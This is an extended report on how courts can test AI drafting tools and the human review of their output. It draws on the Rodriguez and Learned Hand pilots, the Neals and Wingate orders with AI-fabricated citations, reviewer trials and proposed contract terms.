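Ordinary case files may contain too few difficult situations to show how a tool handles them. The court can create more by copying a sound case file and changing one thing in the copy.

| Trap | How to plant it | What a good draft does |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled case | Add a case to one side's brief that a higher court has since overruled | Points out that the case is no longer good law |
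| False premise | Add a sentence to the landlord's brief about an admission that the tenant never made | Notes that the transcript contains no such admission |
| Missing exhibit | Remove an exhibit but leave the references to it | Reports that it is missing and doesn't guess what it contained |

The court should run the tool on the original file as well. If the tool reports a missing exhibit in both versions, it hasn't detected the trap. Lawyers should write down the right response before the test, so that nobody lowers the standard after seeing the drafts.

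A judge's instruction can contain a false premise too. The court could tell the tool to refuse the invented tenant's application "because she has no evidence" and check whether the draft mentions the hospital letter. This test is especially important if judges decide before the tool drafts, because drafting may be the last chance to notice that the file contradicts the decision.

Traps show whether a tool checks what the parties and the judge tell it or merely repeats it. They reveal only the weaknesses that somebody thought to test. They don't show how often the situations they test occur in real files, so a tool that fails half the traps won't necessarily fail in half its cases. A vendor who knows the traps can prepare for them, so the court should keep them secret and write new ones for each round.

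### Repeated runs and swapped details

An LLM usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same file and instruction can produce different drafts. To measure the variation, the court should run each file several times, in a new session each time, and compare the drafts' outcomes, cited authorities and grave errors. If a grave error appears in 10% of runs on a file, one run has a 90% chance of missing it. Ten runs have a 65% chance of revealing it, and 29 runs raise the chance to 95%.

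Repetition doesn't replace a larger sample, because ten runs on each of six files still cover only six cases. It also can't reveal a consistent mistake, so a tool that overlooks the same badly scanned page every time will look reliable.

Once the court knows how much the drafts vary when the input stays the same, it can test whether irrelevant details affect them. The simplest test is to reverse the order of the briefs. Suppose the result changes in nine of 60 files when the landlord's brief comes first instead of second. If it also changes in eight of 60 when the court repeats the run with the order unchanged, the order probably makes little difference. When judges supply the outcome, scorers should instead compare how fully each draft answers the two sides.

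Swapping the party labels needs more care because the law often treats the parties differently. A plaintiff usually has to prove the claim, so swapping "plaintiff" and "defendant" could rightly change the result. The court should swap only labels that shouldn't matter, such as the names of two companies in a contract dispute, and leave each argument and the burden of proof where they were.

These swaps can show that a tool favours the brief it reads first or a familiar company name. They don't detect an error that is the same in both versions. For example, a tool that always misreads the rule on notice will do so whichever brief comes first.

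### Judge Rodriguez's trial

In *Judging AI* (2025), Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas federal judge who uses AI to build chronologies, describes a closed-case test on one of his own cases. Advocacy groups, voters and an election official had challenged about two dozen provisions of a Texas election law. The trial produced testimony from about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. Rodriguez uploaded the trial testimony, exhibits, briefs and earlier orders to Merlin, a tool built for lawyers to search large collections of documents.

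The search function worked well and helped Rodriguez's staff find testimony without complicated keyword searches. He also compared a summary by Merlin with one by an intern. Within seconds, Merlin described how voters can cast a ballot from their car, drawing on several witnesses and linking to their testimony. The intern's summary was more focused, and Rodriguez thought it would have been more useful in an opinion. He acknowledges that the comparison was uneven because he had asked the intern to cover only one witness on one day.

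For the drafting test, he waited until he had published his own ruling and kept it out of the uploaded files. Merlin used the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 1,685 summaries of the documents and then to draft a ruling from those summaries. This method makes a huge record manageable, but the draft will miss any fact that the summaries leave out.

Rodriguez first asked the tool for a full opinion on whether a restriction on paid canvassing near mail-in ballots violated free speech. Only two or three of the draft's 12 pages were relevant. The draft also discussed parties he had already dismissed from the case and other parts of the law. Its account of standing, the requirement that a plaintiff have a real stake in the dispute, listed general kinds of harm without showing which plaintiffs had suffered them because of this restriction.

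The draft applied strict scrutiny, the same demanding legal test the judge used. Rodriguez suspects it did so only because the plaintiffs, who wanted that test, had filed more briefs than the defendants. If so, the tool got the right answer for a bad reason. A court could test this by removing the repetitive briefs and running the file again several times.

He then asked only for findings of fact and gave much more detailed instructions, naming the parties and the disputed terms and requesting testimony with citations. He called the ten-page result impressive. It included specific, accurate examples, such as a teachers' union that had replaced much of its canvassing with texts, letters and phone calls.

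But the instructions had already settled much of what a judge has to decide. Rodriguez asked for conclusions "showing how" the restriction had limited the plaintiffs' speech, and for examples of witnesses who found it confusing. Neither request called for evidence that some groups had carried on as before, or that other witnesses understood the rule. Rodriguez acknowledges that he had to build some judgments into the prompt. The result therefore shows that the tool could find support for a conclusion, which is easier than weighing the evidence on both sides. A useful follow-up would be to ask the tool for findings that the restriction had not limited speech. If that draft sounded equally confident, the judge would know that the confident tone came from the instructions.

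The earlier problem may also have partly remained. The detailed prompt named five plaintiff organisations, but three of Rodriguez's seven examples of reduced activity concern two other groups. Testimony about them might still be relevant, since the plaintiffs argued that the restriction was too broad. A scorer would have to check whether the canvassing restriction or another part of the law had led these groups to change their behaviour.

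Rodriguez's test is good evidence that a vague request about a large record can produce a mostly useless draft, and that better instructions can help a great deal. It doesn't provide an error rate. He tested one case with a model that is now old, the vendor helped with the first prompt, and he scored the drafts himself, knowing who had written them. He also doesn't report how many facts the better draft left out. He knew the case well, which made him a good judge of relevance, but a judge who hadn't just finished the trial might not have known how to fix the prompt.

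In the article, Rodriguez ruled out using generative AI for orders he would file. He later told Wu that he sometimes uses it to draft a ruling after deciding how to rule, in areas of law he knows particularly well. That restriction fits the results of his experiment, but it didn't measure how many errors he would catch.

### The Learned Hand pilots

Learned Hand, founded by former federal appeals court clerk Shlomo Klapper, sells a drafting and research tool for courts. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reports that the product combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Judges upload the case materials and get an organised record, legal research, an analysis and a draft suited to the type of motion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, the tool can also use samples of a judge's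 writing. This could save editing time, but might make a poor draft look more like the judge's own work.

| Court | Agreement | Users | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County Superior Court | About $314,000, into early 2027 | Six judges and their research attorneys | Research, summaries and draft tentative rulings on civil motions |
| Riverside County Superior Court | $10,000 | Seven civil and probate attorneys | Research memos, but no tentative rulings |
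| Michigan Supreme Court | Contract announced in August 2025 | Judges' staff | Reviewing applications for permission to appeal |

A tentative ruling is a decision that the judge can still change. In Los Angeles, the motions include requests to decide a case without a trial or to approve a class-action settlement.

The contract also includes a plan to test the tool in criminal, family and probate cases. It permits use on motions to suppress, which ask a court to exclude evidence from a criminal trial, and on requests for relief after a conviction. One judge who spoke to CalMatters was alarmed that colleagues had suggested using it for claims of racial bias in convictions and sentences. Klapper and the court's executive officer, David Slayton, denied any such plan, though a court spokesperson confirmed that the contract would allow it. Slayton said the tool would stay in the civil division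 until the court had found it effective there.

Riverside is more tentative about expansion. Its chief executive said the court had no criteria for it because the court was still asking whether the tool helps staff. That is a sensible early question, but answering it won't show whether the drafts are accurate. Attorneys may find a memo helpful because they don't know what it left out. In emails about where the tool could save the most work, the court had already suggested criminal matters with the largest paper records, including challenges to death sentences.

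Michigan already uses the tool in criminal as well as civil cases. A bad summary could make a strong application look hopeless, and a refusal may end the appeal, so mistakes can be serious even though the task sounds more limited than drafting a judgment. An evaluation there should therefore measure how often the tool omits an applicant's best argument.

### Which safeguards the company describes

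The company relies mainly on restricted sources and repeated checks. In its announcement about Michigan, Learned Hand (2025) quotes Klapper describing a "closed universe" of verified legal authorities and guidance from the court. In its later announcement about Los Angeles, the company promises links to the case file and "multiple verification passes". Klapper told the Los Angeles Times that a process called Deep Verify examines every sentence of a draft order to make sure the facts match the citations.

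If this works as he describes, it should catch many errors of commission. It can't by itself catch errors of omission, because if the draft leaves out an argument, there is no sentence about it to check. In the invented eviction case, checking every sentence might turn up the hospital letter, since the draft says there is no evidence, but nothing in the draft would lead the checker to the rent receipt. Limiting the tool to a closed set of sources doesn't solve this either, because it can still miss a document in that set.

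The other safeguard is the judge, and Los Angeles requires judges in its pilot to review and edit a draft before adopting it as a tentative ruling. Critics, including the county's district attorney, worry that the draft will already have influenced the judges.

### What the pilots have published

No test results from any of the three pilots seem to be public. In Michigan, users compared the tool's output with the court's own work from past cases, which is a good design, but Learned Hand doesn't report the number of cases, the error rate or the scoring rules. In its Los Angeles announcement, Learned Hand mentions a "rigorous evaluation" by the court but gives no results. The company told CalMatters in May 2026 that it tests for accuracy and bias but had not yet published its findings.

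Klapper argues that software has an advantage over human judges because people can test it for bias. He is right that a court can run the same file a hundred times with different names, which it could never do with a judge. But outsiders can't count this as an advantage until somebody publishes the tests.

The Los Angeles court evaluates the tool every quarter against what it expects of law clerks: accurate research, sound analysis, neutral writing and reliable work. These are the right qualities to test, but the court hasn't said how well the tool must do to pass, and officials wouldn't describe in detail how they would decide whether to use it in criminal and family cases.

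It's also unclear whether the judges are testing the tool on live cases. A spokesperson told CalMatters that they test it on motions the court has already decided, but the contract permits live cases. The rule about editing drafts before adopting them would serve little purpose if the judges worked only on decided motions. The difference matters to the parties because only a test on a live case can affect them. Both California courts refused to say whether plaintiffs know that the tool is being tested on their cases.

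The news since June has been about the business. Law360's *Legal AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused Learned Hand* reports that Clio, a large legal software company, has bought the start-up. Legal Futures' *Clio recruits former Chief Justice Bridget Mary McCormack* (2026) adds that the former head of Michigan's Supreme Court will lead Clio's work with the judiciary. Clio also bought the legal research company vLex in 2025. If Clio connects Learned Hand to a different case-law database, courts will have to repeat any tests they have done.

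A court can publish results from a pilot without revealing confidential files. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a 98-day trial in which 22 judges used nine AI assistants for tasks such as editing, translation and finding provisions of law. The court didn't allow the assistants to draft judgments. It scored them on 90 invented questions. The writing and translation assistants averaged 9.3 to 9.8 out of 10, and the legal research assistants averaged 7.8 to 9.0. The citation assistant also made something up during testing. Microsoft updated the platform halfway through the trial, which changed how the assistants behaved, so the team had to test everything again.

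Even these results give only a rough idea of reliability. Ninety questions for nine assistants is an average of ten each, and one failure in ten would be consistent with a true failure rate from under 1% to about 45%. But Québec disclosed its scores and a failure, so other courts can judge the evidence. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) proposes a secure test environment that the judiciary would control. This could let courts repeat such tests without depending on a vendor's demonstration.

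### What an adequate evaluation would report

For the Los Angeles pilot, a useful public report would include:

- the product version, the underlying models, the instructions and the test dates
- how many motions of each type the court tested, how it chose them, and whether they were live
- the share of drafts with a grave error, with its margin of uncertainty, and separate counts for each criterion on the scoring sheet
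- the same figures for clerks' drafts from the same files
- how the tool handled traps, swapped details and repeated runs
- the time that judges and attorneys spent, including checking and rewriting
- the results that would lead the court to expand, restrict or end the pilot, which it should fix before seeing the scores

Good results on civil motions wouldn't justify extending the tool to criminal cases. A motion to suppress may depend on a few seconds of testimony about a police search, while a motion to approve a settlement depends largely on documents and calculations. To rule out a grave-error rate of 1% or more, the court would need 299 drafts on closed motions to suppress with no grave errors. If two lawyers each spent two hours on every draft at $75 an hour, the scoring would cost about $90,000, more than a quarter of the price of the pilot, and the answer keys would cost extra. The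 court could start with 59 motions for about $18,000, which would rule out a rate of 5% or more if none of the drafts had a grave error.

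## Testing whether human review catches the errors

Scoring a tool's drafts shows a court how many errors reach the reviewer. The court also needs to know how many the reviewer catches, because most policies on AI in courts rely on a judge or clerk to stop bad output. In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges issued orders containing AI-generated errors that nobody in their chambers had caught.

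### The Neals and Wingate orders

On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, set out the errors in the opinion when he asked Neals for an explanation. The opinion attributed to CorMedix a statement that it had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", but the cited source contains no such statement. It also attributed invented quotations to earlier decisions and described courts as having let lawsuits go ahead when they had dismissed them. Those mistakes made the precedents appear to support the judge's ruling more than they did. Neals (2025) explained in a letter that October that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research, although the judge had told his staff not to use generative AI for research or drafting.

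According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, a lawyer for CorMedix listed the errors in a letter to the court three weeks after Neals issued the opinion, and Neals withdrew it the next day. His new opinion in August reached the same result.

On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the docket. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* reports that the order named parties who weren't in the case, misquoted the state law, made factual claims that the record didn't support and mentioned four people who appear nowhere in the case. The state's lawyers asked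 for a correction, and Wingate replaced the order three days after issuing it.

Each judge said that his chambers had released an early draft before the usual review, which includes cite-checking software whose results the clerks verify. The incidents therefore provide no evidence about whether that review would have caught the errors. Neither judge explained how a draft could reach the public docket without it.

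A court needs to measure both how often drafts skip review and how often reviewers miss errors. Suppose 95 of every 100 faulty drafts are reviewed, and reviewers catch the error in 80% of those. They stop 76 drafts, and the other 24 go out with errors. Reviewers missed the error in 19 of those, and the other five skipped review, so better reviewers wouldn't catch them.

### What the judges changed

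In Wingate's chambers, a second law clerk now reviews every draft independently, and staff attach a printed copy of every cited case to the final draft. The printouts should expose an invented case. But the errors the Senate committee listed concerned the parties, the state law and the record, so the second clerk also has to compare the draft with the case file. Wingate didn't say whether the new review includes this comparison.

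Neals put his ban in writing and said he had strengthened his review, but didn't describe how. The intern had already broken the judge's spoken rule and the law school's policy, so a written rule may remove excuses but won't show when someone breaks it. Neals also distinguished generative AI from ordinary research tools with built-in AI. He thinks staff can't avoid those tools, so some AI output will still reach his drafts.

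Other judges think a ban goes too far. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California who trains colleagues on AI, argues that courts should "run towards technology". Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who tested a drafting tool on his own election case, lets his staff use AI. They must clear each new tool with him, run the output through Microsoft Word's editing features and check the content in Westlaw or Lexis. These rules are more practical than a ban that staff may ignore, but none of the three judges has published a figure for how many errors the rules catch.

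Both judges took the faulty orders off the docket so that nobody would cite them. That protects litigants, but an evaluator needs the faulty versions to see which errors reviewers had to catch. A court should keep such orders in an error log, clearly marked as withdrawn.

### Fabrications that came from the parties

A judge who doesn't use AI can still issue an order that contains AI errors, because American judges often ask a lawyer to draft a proposed order and then sign it. Willison (2025) quotes an account of a trial judge who issued an order based on fake cases, apparently in this way, before an appeals court intervened. In a California federal case, fake citations nearly got into a ruling by Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge. He admitted that he had found the cited authorities persuasive, according to Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations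 in court filing* (2025). He then noticed that he couldn't verify some of them, and the law firms had to pay $31,100.

The Washington Times (2025) reported in August that four of the nearly 250 cases in Charlotin's database involved judicial rulings: the Neals order, the Wingate order, a ruling from a Georgia state court and one from India. The database has since grown to more than nine times that size, so it probably contains more rulings now. In the CorMedix and Mississippi cases, the losing side had lawyers with a strong reason to read the order closely, but in a default judgment the court's own review may be the only check.

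### Appropriate reliance as two rates

Williams breaks appropriate reliance into two rates: the share of correct output that the reviewer accepts and the share of incorrect output that the reviewer catches. A court can measure both for each tool and task. Researchers have measured these rates for decades in cockpits, control rooms and clinics.

Suppose a tool produces 200 recommendations, 160 of them right and 40 wrong. The table compares two invented clerks with someone who approves everything.

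| Reviewer | Correct output accepted | Incorrect output caught | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 160 of 160 (100%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 80% |
| Clerk A | 152 of 160 (95%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 84% |
| Clerk B | 120 of 160 (75%) | 36 of 40 (90%) | 78% |

Clerk B makes fewer correct decisions than someone who doesn't read the files, but lets through only four errors, compared with Clerk A's 24. Clerk B also rejects 40 correct recommendations. If each of those rejections takes ten minutes to sort out, that is less than seven hours of work. A court would gladly do that work to prevent wrongful evictions, but might prefer Clerk A if the errors were misspelled names.

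A survey of judges' trust in a tool can't replace these rates, because a judge may distrust the tool and still sign its drafts when busy. Williams follows earlier research in treating trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour.

The rates also don't show whether the tool caused a mistake. A clerk who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without the tool. To find out, a court has to give the same files to other reviewers who don't have the tool.

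### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Worledge and colleagues consider it most damaging when people accept a wrong answer on a task they would have done correctly alone. A clerk who used to look up every payment date in the statements may stop doing so after the software has been right fifty times in a row.

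Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgments to shift towards a number or suggestion they saw first. Suppose a judge would have awarded $20,000 for a landlord's failure to make repairs, but first reads a draft that proposes $40,000. The judge checks the evidence, finds the draft too generous and awards $32,000. The judge has edited the draft, as the policy requires, but reading it first has still raised the award by $12,000.

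Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments in which professional judges showed anchoring and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They also cite a 1975 study of bail decisions, in which judges said they weighed many factors but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A draft ruling resembles such a recommendation, but it also includes written reasons. If the draft discusses only one defence, a judge may check that discussion carefully and never ask whether there was another.

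The way a tool presents its answer can affect how much people rely on it. In earlier research reviewed by Worledge and colleagues, free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Explanations that helped people check the evidence seemed to reduce the problem. The same review describes an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting the important passages of a complaint cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. A court that tests its reviewers should use the product's real screen, because results from a plain text file may not carry over.

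### The trial with 66 law students

Worledge and colleagues tested human review on the Los Angeles debt cases they had already labelled. They recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes, using material designed with one of the court's research attorneys. They then randomly assigned the students to work with or without the Default Assistant, in separate rooms. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 randomly chosen cases. Both groups had the same files and checklist, but only the group with the tool saw its recommendations and the passages it cited.

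With the tool, average accuracy on a requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%. Time per requirement fell by 25.9%, or about 13 seconds. For all seven requirements, that works out to a little over four minutes per case instead of nearly six. Students with the tool were slightly more confident, but the difference could be due to chance.

The tool affected missed defects and false alarms very differently. The table shows how many real defects the students caught and how many sound items they wrongly rejected. These counts are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

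| Requirement | Defects | Caught without tool | Caught with tool | False alarms without tool | False alarms with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date | 32 | 29 (91%) | 31 (97%) | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 (68%) | 12 (63%) | 25 | 9 |
| Consistent request | 18 | 11 (61%) | 17 (94%) | 13 | 18 |
| Charge-off balance | 14 | 11 (79%) | 12 (86%) | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of title | 6 | 3 (50%) | 3 (50%) | 22 | 11 |

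The students made about 167 mistakes without the tool and 91 with it, counting the two requirements that had no defects. Of the 76 mistakes they avoided, 68 were false alarms and eight were missed defects. The tool therefore mostly stopped students from rejecting sound claims, which mainly helps creditors. Debtors gained less, and six of the eight additional defects students caught with the tool involved a single requirement, whether the plaintiff had asked for more than it did in the complaint.

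On the debtor's address, recall fell from 68% to 63%. The difference is one case, which is too small to show that the tool made students worse at finding these defects. But their accuracy on the same requirement rose from 85% to 92%, and a court that saw only that figure would assume they had found more defects. On the chain of title, both groups missed half of the defects. Checking the chain takes more reasoning than looking up a date, and a broken chain can mean that the plaintiff doesn't own the debt.

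### How much the students relied on the tool

The students caught most of the tool's mistakes. Worledge and colleagues counted a case as over-reliance when students with the tool accepted a wrong recommendation and students without it got the answer right. They found only a few such cases for each requirement, and the gains from correct recommendations outweighed them.

The students with the tool also scored slightly higher than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, so they weren't just copying its answers. On the seventh, the consistency of the request, they scored 91% and the tool alone scored 93%. These differences are all too small to prove that people and software together do better than the software alone.

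The study doesn't separate the tool's false flags from the defects it missed. A student can clear up a false flag by checking the page. But when the tool wrongly marks a requirement as satisfied, it shows a tick and a quotation, which gives the student little reason to keep looking. Students could therefore catch most of the tool's mistakes and still miss most of the serious ones.

The paper also doesn't explain a gap in its numbers. Sixty-six students with 12 cases each would produce 792 reviews, but the study reports only 408 (204 in each group), as many as 34 students would produce. Its statistical tests compare pairs of reviews of the same case and appear to treat the pairs as independent. A few unusually careful students in one group could have affected many pairs, so the result may be less certain than the very small p-values indicate.

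### Ten minutes instead of four

At four minutes per case, the court's staff have roughly 20 seconds for each requirement. Students without the tool took about 49 seconds per requirement. The students were also new to the work, while court staff may have handled hundreds of cases.

The tool might help more when staff have less time, because those who can't read the whole file would at least see the cited passages. Worledge and colleagues expect this, but note that the time saved could shrink if both groups use all the time they have. Time pressure might also make staff accept recommendations without opening the cited page. The trial can't show which effect is stronger. It also counted any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so a student who ran out of time automatically missed any remaining defects.

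The students without the tool caught eight of the 11 serious defects that should have barred judgment, and students with it caught nine. The court had rejected none of the six that the audit found among its requests. The students had more time and a checklist that the court doesn't normally use, so a checklist alone might produce much of the improvement. A court should test current practice, a checklist alone and a checklist with the tool, because comparing only the last two can't show what the checklist contributes.

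### What pretrial risk scores show

Research on how judges respond to software is most advanced for pretrial risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign that judges follow these scores blindly. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, the recommendations matched the judge's decisions 70% of the time. Showing the score made no significant difference to the rate of wrong decisions. Several other studies report that judges frequently override the advice, and one found that its influence declined over time.

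The 70% agreement rate doesn't measure reliance, because a judge may agree with advice without being influenced by it. If the judge would have made the recommended decision in 60% of cases without the advice, following it in a quarter of the other cases would raise agreement to 70%.

Overriding an algorithm's advice can be a mistake too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse often jailed people for having an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. In Virginia, overrides of sentencing advice led to longer sentences for Black defendants. An evaluator therefore has to check whether each override was right, since both careful and prejudiced judges could have high override rates.

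These findings provide only limited reassurance about drafting tools. A judge can reject a risk score by ignoring one number, but a judge who rejects a draft has to write a replacement. That takes time, which gives a tired judge a reason to accept the draft.

### How a trial can distort the result

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) points out that only one judge took part in that field trial, and that the judge saw scores only for even-numbered cases. A judge who sees scores for only half the cases may ignore them to treat all defendants consistently. The trial would then underestimate how much the judge would use scores if they came with every case.

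Raji and Liu express this as a simple model. Let *s* be the share of past cases in which the judge saw advice, *b* the judge's basic willingness to follow it, and *a* the extra willingness that comes from seeing it regularly. When the advice differs from the judge's own view, the chance that the judge follows it is

J = *b* + *a* × *s*.

ρ is the difference between how often the software recommends bail and how often the judge would impose it without advice. The measured effect of the software is ρ × J. Suppose *b* is 0.2, *a* is 0.4 and ρ is 20 percentage points. If the judge sees advice in half the cases, J is 0.4 and the effect is 20 × 0.4 = 8 points. If the judge sees it in every case, J is 0.6 and the effect is 20 × 0.6 = 12 points.

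A trial that shows judges only half of the high-risk warnings can also overestimate the effect of the full system, because judges may tire of the warnings when they are more frequent. Judges may also start ignoring the software after they see it make mistakes. When Raji and Liu applied their models to data from the field trial, the estimated effect for one group of defendants changed by up to a factor of ten. They simulated the decisions using assumptions about how judges would respond, so the result shows how large the distortion could be but doesn't establish that it happened.

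One recommended design randomly assigns judges as well as cases, so that some judges always have the tool and others never do. This works poorly in a small court. With one judge in each group, evaluators couldn't separate the effect of the tool from the differences between the two judges. A court with six judges could instead have each judge work for several weeks with the tool and several weeks without it, in random order. This compares each judge's work with the tool to the same judge's work without it, although judges who use the tool first may remember what they learned from it.

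### A planted-error test

A court can measure its own reviewers by giving them drafts with known errors. The following is a proposal, not an established standard:

1. **Choose closed cases.** Start with drafts that lawyers have already scored against an answer key, and correct every error they found.
2. **Plant errors of several types.** Use mistakes the tool has really made, such as a misstated holding or a missing defence. Put no more than one in each draft, and leave many drafts clean to measure how often reviewers accept correct output.
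3. **Use the real reviewers and the real conditions.** The clerks and judges who will check the tool's work should take the test, on the same screens and with the time they normally have. A retired judge with a free afternoon will probably catch more.
4. **Time each review.** If the best reviewers spend 40 minutes per draft and the court has planned for ten, their catch rate won't hold in daily work.
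5. **Vary when reviewers see the draft.** Randomly choose half of the reviews in which the reviewer must record an outcome and brief reasons before opening the draft. In the others, the reviewer gets the draft with the file.
6. **Check the corrections.** Somebody should read the final version as well as the list of errors the reviewer marked.

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) gives a good reason for the last step. In a Louisiana case, a law clerk found fabricated quotes in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to fix them and filed the result without rereading it. The judge found seven false or distorted quotes. A test that ended when the clerk spotted the problem would have recorded the review as a success.

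The court should report catch rates separately for each type of error. In the invented results below, reviewers saw 40 errors of each type. The last two columns combine these rates with how often the tool makes each type of error, which the court knows from testing the drafts.

| Planted error | Caught | Plausible range | Errors per 1,000 drafts | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 38 of 40 (95%) | 83–99% | 20 | 1 |
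| Wrong fact from the record | 28 of 40 (70%) | 55–82% | 40 | 12 |
| Misstated holding | 24 of 40 (60%) | 45–74% | 50 | 20 |
| Missing defence | 10 of 40 (25%) | 14–40% | 60 | 45 |

Reviewers catch 63% of errors overall, but the rate differs between invented cases and missing defences. After review, 1,000 drafts still contain 78 errors, 45 of which are missing defences. More citation checking would hardly reduce the total of 78.

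To measure anchoring, the court can choose a file that a judge could lawfully decide either way and prepare two sound drafts with opposite outcomes. Suppose 30 reviewers start with the draft that grants the application, and 18 grant it. Another 30 start with the draft that refuses it, and 11 grant it. If this gap of 23 percentage points nearly disappears when reviewers decide before they see a draft, that would suggest that the order of reading matters. With only 30 reviewers in each group, a gap of this size could still be chance, so courts would probably have to run the test together to get enough reviewers.

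Reviewers who know about the test will read more carefully than usual, and they will be more alert if half the drafts have errors than if one in 20 does. But at one in 20, a court would need 800 drafts to get 40 errors of a single type. It can plant errors more often to save time, as long as it treats the results as an upper limit on the share of errors reviewers catch in ordinary work.

The court should test separately whether a draft can skip review altogether. Someone can try to publish an unreviewed order in a practice version of the court's filing system. If the system accepts it, the court could make the mistake that Neals and Wingate described, no matter how good its reviewers are.

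### Planted errors in live cases

Testing reviewers during their normal work would give more realistic results, because they wouldn't know which draft was part of the test, but it could also harm a real person. Both federal judges said their staff had released the wrong version of a draft, and the same accident could put a planted error into a binding order.

A planted error may still affect the ruling even if it is removed before the judge signs. Suppose the planted error is a false statement that a tenant admitted owing the rent. The judge reads the draft, learns an hour later that the admission was invented, and then has to decide whether the tenant is credible. If anchoring affects judges, the correction may not undo the first impression. The tenant never agreed to take that risk and can't find out whether the error affected the case. A court shouldn't plant substantive errors in any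 live draft that the deciding judge will read.

A safer method is to put closed cases into the normal queue under new names and dates. The reviewer believes the file is live, but a mistake can't hurt any party. The judges and staff should agree to the programme in advance, without knowing which files are tests. One person outside the review should keep the list of test files and make sure the court never issues a test order. The court should also limit the number of test files, because reviewing them delays real cases. It shouldn't use the results to punish individual clerks, who might then protect their scores by rejecting everything doubtful.

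A court can also estimate its catch rate from live drafts without planting anything. Two reviewers check the same drafts independently. If the first finds *n*₁ errors, the second finds *n*₂ and they have *m* in common, the total is roughly

N = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

If two reviewers of the same draft find 12 and 10 errors, with six in common, the draft probably contains about 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. This estimate assumes that all errors are equally easy to find and that one reviewer's success doesn't depend on the other's. In practice, both will tend to find the obvious errors and miss the hard ones, so the true number is likely higher. The method is least reliable for omissions, because two people who read only the draft will usually overlook the same missing argument.

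### Whether a human in the loop is enough

Some evidence supports relying on human review. Students in the Los Angeles trial caught most of the tool's mistakes, and judges often reject risk scores. Williams reports that New York's advisory committee on AI thinks a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. This makes sense if the judge already knows the file and can recognise a bad draft.

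But a judge who knows the file only through the draft isn't in that position. The state bar association's AI committee questioned whether "supervision-without-understanding" can work, but still told lawyers to vet their tools. Errors of omission remain the most serious problem with treating human review as sufficient. Under the reforms in Wingate's chambers, a printed copy of every cited case can't reveal a controlling case that the draft doesn't cite, and a second clerk who starts from the same draft may miss it too.

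The Default Assistant partly avoids the problem because its task has a fixed checklist. If a file lacks a sworn declaration, the screen still shows a line for one, and the reviewer has to mark it. An overlooked omission therefore appears as a wrong answer that someone can check. A draft ruling has no such checklist unless the court adds one.

A court can create a similar checklist for each case. Before opening the draft, a clerk reads the parties' papers and lists every claim, defence and request that the ruling has to address, without researching the answers. The clerk can then compare the list with the draft in a few minutes, which would expose a missing defence but not a missing precedent. To find missing precedents, someone has to search the law independently, at least where an error would be grave.

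These steps take time, and the planted-error test can show whether they are worth it. Suppose the list takes 25 minutes per case and raises the catch rate for missing defences from 25% to 80%. If a clerk needs three hours to write a ruling and the tool's draft takes an hour to check and edit, the court still saves more than an hour and a half. If the clerk also has to spend two hours repeating the legal research, using the draft takes longer than writing the ruling unaided, and the court would do better to have the clerk write it and use the software only to check it.

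## Contracts, pilots, monitoring and outside audit

A court can run the tests described so far only if its vendor contract allows them, and the judges who need the results may have no part in negotiating it. Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge who chairs a judicial technology committee, told CalMatters that until recently she hadn't known that the Learned Hand tool might be used outside civil cases. She said ethical limits keep judges out of contract negotiations. Judges in that position should give the negotiators a written list of terms before talks start.

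### Contract terms an evaluation depends on

| Term | What it should allow | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test access | Running the court's own closed files, including planted traps, before and after purchase | The court sees only the vendor's demonstration |
| Publication | Publishing methods, scores and failures without the vendor's approval | Other courts repeat the work or never hear of the failure |
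| Notice of changes | Advance notice of a new model, instruction, search system or database, with time to test it | Old results describe a product nobody uses any more |
| Logs | Exporting every instruction, retrieved passage and draft, with the version and time | Nobody can work out how an error arose |
| Data limits | No training on court data, resale or analysis without written permission | Sealed facts can leak, and the model may remember the test cases |
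| Audit | Access for an auditor the court chooses, covering legal and factual errors as well as security | The vendor decides what outsiders can examine |
| Exit | Leaving for any reason, with the data and logs in a usable format | The court keeps a poor tool because leaving costs too much |

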